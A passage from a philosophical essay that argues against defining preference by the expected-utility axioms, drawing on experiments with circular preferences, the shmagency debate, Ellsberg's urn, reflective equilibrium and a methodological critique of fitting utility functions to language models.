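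Experiments can also show that a recommended definition would be useless. Of the subjects who accepted independence in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, 75% violated it at least once in a handful of choices. If someone has preferences only when all their choices satisfy all the axioms, hardly anyone in these experiments had any. We already use "preference" for whatever leads people to choose one gamble over another, and under this definition we would need another word for it. The commenter would presumably say that these people satisfy the axioms approximately, but that requires a way to measure how close someone is, and the obvious one, counting circles, doesn't work.

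Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with someone who prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, from 0 to 101, with one exception. If she prefers 0 to 2, her preferences contain one circle: 2 over 1, 1 over 0, and 0 over 2. If she prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100 circles, one for each number in between. Either way, reversing that one preference would make her preferences transitive. In the second case, she is nearly transitive if we count the changes needed and badly intransitive if we count the circles. We can't tell which to count from the commenter's intuition about the word "preference".

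### Utility functions for language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran similar tests on language models. They made the models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving someone's life, and then fitted a utility function to the answers. The function gave each outcome a bell curve instead of a single number, to allow for mixed answers when two outcomes had similar utilities.

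The utility function fitted larger models better. Circular preferences became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% in the largest, and the utilities of lotteries came closer to the averages of their outcomes' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that some of their values are disturbing. For example, the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that lives in the United States are worth less than lives in Pakistan.

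This is better evidence than the trivial function that assigns 1 to whatever an agent does, because each outcome's utility has to fit its comparisons with many other outcomes. But the fitted function couldn't have been circular whatever the models answered, because, as Regenwetter and colleagues point out, utilities with bell curves always imply transitive majority choices. Circles in the answers would only make the fit worse. The evidence for consistency is therefore the quality of the fit and the separate count of circles, not the existence of the function.

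The forced choice is a bigger problem for the claim about lives. A model that had to name one of two outcomes couldn't answer that all lives count equally. If it leaned slightly towards one country for any reason, such as the wording of the question, the fitted function would turn that into a difference in value. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders, so a habit of picking the first option doesn't favour either outcome. But that habit then looks the same as indifference, even if the model has no attitude to the outcomes. Allowing "equally good" and "can't compare" as answers would be a simple way to test how much the result depends on the forced choice.

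It also matters whether the function predicts anything besides answers to this kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models more often named the outcome with the highest fitted utility when the question was open-ended. This is a useful check, but it only covers what a model writes about outcomes, and a system might act quite differently when carrying out a task. If the function also predicted a system's actions, we would have good reason to say that this system has something like a utility function. We still couldn't tell whether the smaller models, whose choices more often went in circles, had inconsistent preferences or none.

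## How a basic assumption of this kind can be defended or rejected

According to premise 5, a critic can oppose the commenter's assumptions about "preference" and "should" only by reductio or by offering a better set of assumptions, although the commenter was willing to hear of other ways to settle philosophical questions. What counts against an assumption depends on what kind of assumption it is, and this one could be any of four kinds:

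| If the assumption is | it fails if |
|---|---|
| a truth about the word "preference" | people who understand the word correctly apply it to circular attitudes |
| a proposed new definition | another definition is more useful |
| a condition of being an agent | something without a utility function can act for reasons |
| a norm | its consequences are harder to accept than giving it up |

### Meanings and new definitions

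A truth about meaning, such as "bachelors are unmarried", needs no other defence, but we can't learn from it whether a particular man is a bachelor. Similarly, if transitivity were part of the meaning of "preference", we would still have to find out whether Mira has any preferences. The commenter wanted an AI to work out a person's utility function, but we can't infer from the meaning of a word that the person has one.

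A defender can instead propose replacing the everyday concept with a newly defined one, which Carnap called *explication*. One of his examples was "fish", a word that once covered whales. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that was more useful for stating general laws, but this didn't show that the older use of the word was meaningless.

Davidson and colleagues described their 1955 paper as an explication of a *rational* pattern of preferences, so Mr S. still has preferences under their definition. They compared this work with Peano's axioms for arithmetic, which describe how the natural numbers are ordered but not what numbers are. Their own axioms also fit mountains ranked by height and cars ranked by price. They expected such systems to be useful more because they help people reformulate problems than because they closely fit common sense.

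This attitude made completeness easy for them to accept. They doubted that it makes sense to ask whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, but their axiom requires comparisons only within a given set of options. If someone can't compare a statue with an opera, we can put the two in different sets. The commenter can't do this, because a utility function over whole universes has to rank universes that differ in both statues and operas.

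Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, put a star after a term they have redefined to distinguish it from the original. Suppose we write "preference\*" for an attitude that satisfies all the axioms. Mr S. then has preferences but no preferences\*. That gives us no reason to stop saying that he prefers each job to the next. We use "preference" to explain why he pays the department head, and we can't use "preference\*" for that. An economist who studies the demand for bread may still find "preference\*" more useful, but its usefulness for some purposes doesn't support the claim that other ways of speaking make no sense.

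### Opting out of being an agent

One could develop the commenter's view of instrumental rationality into a stronger defence by arguing that anyone who acts for reasons already has a utility function, so no agent can consistently reject the assumption. Philosophers who try to derive norms from the nature of agency in this way are called *constitutivists*, and they include Korsgaard and J. David Velleman. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein, 2015) explains the appeal of this approach. We can ask of any ordinary norm why we should follow it, and it seems we can answer only by citing another norm. If a norm applied to us simply because we are agents, we would not need to cite another.

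The philosopher David Enoch objected in 2006 by comparing agency with chess. Chess players aim at checkmate, so the correct move is the one most likely to achieve it. But if the building is about to collapse, a player has no reason to make that move and should leave. The rules of chess matter only to someone with a reason to play, and Enoch argues that the same is true of agency. He imagines a *shmagent*, who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is essential to agency and doesn't mind lacking it. Mr S. could similarly say that he has "shmeferences", which guide his choices as preferences would but sometimes go in circles, and ask why he should exchange them for preferences.

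Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already exercising agency, because asking for and weighing reasons is what agents do. A chess player, by contrast, can step outside the game to ask whether to go on playing.

Silverstein doesn't think agency is inescapable, since people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. He argues that Enoch's question has two versions. In the first, an agent asks whether to remain one, as a soldier does when deciding whether to throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. This is an ordinary practical question that whatever norm governs agents can answer. The second version is about a being that isn't an agent, and it makes no sense, because only something that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. We could invent the word "raction" for what rocks do, but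 there would still be no reasons for raction. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

These replies may save constitutivism, but they don't help the commenter. Ferrero describes agents as able to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them. Mr S. can do all of this, and he can say why he prefers each job to the next, so he is an agent with circular preferences and doesn't have to call himself a shmagent. Enoch accepted the constitutivists' descriptions of agency for the sake of argument, but a critic of the commenter doesn't have to. The commenter would first have to show that acting for reasons requires a utility function, which the critic denies.

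### What a reductio can do

A reductio ad absurdum rejects a claim by supposing that it is true and deriving something unacceptable from it, such as a contradiction. For example, if there were a largest whole number, adding one to it would give a larger whole number. This is a contradiction, so there is no largest whole number.

Most reductios in philosophy are weaker than a proof that derives a contradiction from the assumption alone. They usually rely on other premises, so one could reject one of those instead, and the conclusion is often only strange, so one could accept it. In 1733 the mathematician Giovanni Saccheri tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate by supposing it false. He derived many odd results and finally rejected one as repugnant to the nature of straight lines. Later mathematicians accepted such results as theorems of a different geometry.

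Both sides have used a reductio in the dispute over Savage's version of independence, the *sure-thing principle*. It says that if two options have the same result in some circumstances, changing that shared result shouldn't change which option you prefer. In an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. You can bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random:

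| Bet | Red ball | Blue ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Prize | Nothing | Nothing |
| Blue | Nothing | Prize | Nothing |
| Not red | Nothing | Prize | Prize |
| Not blue | Prize | Nothing | Prize |

Many people prefer betting on "red" to betting on "blue", because they know that 30 balls are red. They also prefer "not red" to "not blue", because they know that 60 balls are not red. But adding a prize for a yellow ball to the first two bets turns "red" into "not blue" and "blue" into "not red". By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers "red" to "blue" should therefore prefer "not blue" to "not red". No probabilities fit both preferences either, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse.

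Defenders of the principle find it absurd that changing the prize for a yellow ball should reverse anyone's preference, since both bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow. Critics object that keeping the principle has absurd consequences. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". You don't know what either word means, or even whether the talk is about enzymes, grammar or algebra. Yet if you satisfy all of Savage's axioms, you must have an exact probability, such as 72.3%, that all cydophines are abordites. They argue that anyone who insists on all the axioms should regard Savage's theorem as an "impossibility result", because it derives something plainly counterintuitive from principles that seemed compelling.

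Both sides reason correctly from their premises. If you find an invented probability less absurd than being influenced by the yellow balls, you will keep the principle. The invented probability may seem worse if a government is deciding whether to attack a country that might be building nuclear weapons, and would attack at a probability of 90% but not at 20%. Even then, the critics' reductio doesn't show which axiom is at fault. One could instead give up completeness and decline to rank bets on things one knows nothing about.

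### Fitting principles to cases

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman suggested how to proceed when principles and particular judgments conflict. We give up a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. We keep adjusting both until they agree. John Rawls applied this method to justice and called its result *reflective equilibrium*. The method allows us to revise both the axioms and our reactions to Mr S., Mira and Ellsberg's urn.

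Meacham and Weisberg recommend a similar approach to decision theory and call it "modest". They say we should justify claims about how people ought to choose as we justify moral claims, by considering their advantages and disadvantages and comparing the claims with our considered judgments about many situations. The immodest alternative is to look for a decisive proof in a representation theorem.

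They also remark that the premises of a convincing argument should be more plausible than its conclusion. Consider the principle that if A is more likely than B, and C is incompatible with both, then "A or C" is more likely than "B or C". One can argue for it from axioms about preference and a rule about which bets to prefer, but the principle is more obvious than the axioms, so the argument is unlikely to convince anyone who doubts the principle. The same standard counts against the commenter, because people who doubt that they have a utility function over whole universes are unlikely to find it more obvious that they can rank every pair of universes.

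Gilboa and colleagues compare rationality with morality. It seems right to give money to a beggar in the street and also to treat all equally poor people alike. You can't do both, and most people compromise. Gilboa and colleagues regard Savage's axioms as principles of consistency, like "treat equals equally", which can conflict with other demands, such as having evidence for one's beliefs. When they do, we should ask which choice is *more* rational, and there may be no perfectly rational one.

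We might also accept an axiom in some situations and doubt it in others. Suppose one urn has 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another has 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. To show that this preference violates the sure-thing principle, we have to consider cases where balls drawn from the two urns differ in colour. But people who bet on only one urn never find out whether the colours differ. They choose among four bets, while Savage's theory requires them to rank 16. Gilboa and colleagues find the principle more convincing for Ellsberg's single urn, where the yellow balls are a natural part of the problem.

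A familiar weakness of reflective equilibrium is that two people could follow it carefully and end up with different principles. But it gives them a way to work through their disagreement, and neither can end the discussion by reporting an intuition about the word "preference".

### Standing by a choice

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a test that lets people judge their own choices. *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa 2014) describes a choice as irrational for you if you would feel uneasy or embarrassed when someone analysed it for you. The analysis can't include new facts, because regretting a bet after you lose it doesn't make the bet irrational. You must also have been able to carry out the analysis yourself.

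Gilboa contrasts two kinds of failure. *Framing effects* occur when people choose differently because of how the options are worded. Students in many of Gilboa's classes showed these effects, and none defended their choices. Chess players, however, needn't be embarrassed by playing badly. If the rules make the game finite, either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. Nobody had worked out which when Gilboa wrote, and a player who learns that one of the three must be true still won't know what move to make next.

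If people regret breaking an axiom once they understand it, it makes sense to teach them the axiom, but if they are content to go on breaking it, theorists should change the theory. Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, adds that theorists can't settle by reasoning alone whether transitivity is more basic than independence. We have to ask people, and the answer may depend on their education or culture. The experiments on reflection suggest that many people would regret having circular preferences, which violate transitivity, but that far fewer would regret violating independence.

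Gilboa acknowledges that the test has strange consequences. We can't apply it by observing choices alone, and someone too confused to follow the analysis counts as rational because he isn't embarrassed. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a harder case. A graduate student is certain that he is one of the world's best economists, and when he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors can't recognize his talent. The paper calls him delusional, though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Since he isn't embarrassed, he seems to pass Gilboa's test too.

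Under a later refinement, a decision is *objectively* rational if one can convince any reasonable person that it is right, and *subjectively* rational if nobody can convince the person making it that it is wrong. The student's decisions could then at most be subjectively rational. The distinction also applies to Mira's choice between music and law. She may be unable to convince every reasonable person that either career is right for her, but nobody may be able to convince her that the one she picks is wrong. Gilboa expects objective rationality to leave many choices open in this way, so objective rationality doesn't require complete preferences.

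### Asking "why" until the answers run out

The commenter defended the appeal to intuition by saying that all reasoning ends in intuition if you ask "why" often enough. There is an old argument for a similar conclusion. If we ask for a reason for a claim, then for a reason for that reason, and so on, either the reasons never end, or they lead back to the original claim, or we stop at something for which we have no further reason. Ferrero shows how hard it is to find a natural place to stop. If we invented a wider activity called "uberagency", which included both agents and shmagents, someone could say they didn't care about uberagency either.

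But even if all reasons end in basic assumptions, some of those assumptions are more secure than others. "Two plus two is four" and "a raise of $10 a year must give Mira a preference if she had none before" may both rest on intuition. Almost everyone accepts the arithmetic however long they think about it, and rejecting it would mean giving up a great deal of other knowledge. Many people reject the claim about Mira, and we could give it up without much trouble.

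The commenter also stopped giving reasons too early. We can examine the arguments people have offered for and against each axiom, including the money pumps. The fact that reasons end somewhere doesn't show that they end at the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. And if reporting an intuition were enough, the critic in the exchange could have replied that they seemed to have circular preferences often.

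### Attacks that premise 5 leaves out

A critic can reject a basic assumption without offering a rival one. A doctor can rule out measles without knowing what the patient has, and we can reject a claim about all preferences without a complete theory of preference. The critic also doesn't need to derive an absurd conclusion from the assumption if the defender's argument for it contains a mistake.

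One such mistake is using a word in two senses. Gilboa and colleagues distinguish *raw preferences*, such as taking chocolate cake instead of broccoli without thinking, from *reasoned choice*, in which people think before they decide. Nearly everyone obviously has raw preferences, and reasoned choices should plausibly be transitive. These two points don't show that everyone has transitive preferences, because "preference" means something different in each. People also have raw preferences about far fewer things than they can make reasoned choices about. Suppose someone offers Bob a bet on whether there will be a nuclear war in Asia in the next five years. He probably won't have a preference about taking it until he has thought about how likely such a war is.

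An argument can also have a faulty form. Meacham and Weisberg give this example: if I wear a seat belt, I'll drive faster, and I ought to wear a seat belt, so I ought to drive faster. They suspect a similar mistake in the argument that we ought to satisfy the axioms and therefore ought to maximize expected utility. This mistake would be different from confusing people who maximize expected utility with people we can represent as doing so.

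A critic can show that the assumption makes no difference. Suppose Mary leaves her job for another. To describe this as a choice between Savage's acts, we have to decide which uncertainties to include, such as her future salary, her colleagues, how secure each job is, or whether hard work leads to promotion. We can build many models of her choice, and each contains countless other choices that nobody has seen her make. Gilboa and colleagues therefore think that saying a rational person satisfies the axioms in *some* model is a weak claim, and perhaps an empty one. The commenter's claim has the same problem if any utility function, over options described in any way, would satisfy it.

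Finally, a critic can try to *debunk* an intuition by explaining why people would have it even if it were false. Gilboa and colleagues report that generations of economic theorists learned to analyse every problem by assigning probabilities and maximizing expected utility, and that most now accept this as the way to do it. People who first meet "preference" in textbooks that teach this method may come to find circular preferences inconceivable, however common they are. This wouldn't prove the intuition false, since the textbooks might be right. Critics' intuitions can have such explanations too. Voorhoeve and Binmore, for example, trace circular judgments to a mental shortcut. Training probably isn't the only reason people think they *should* avoid circular preferences, since most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects accepted transitivity after a short explanation. It better explains why someone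 would think that nobody *can* have them.
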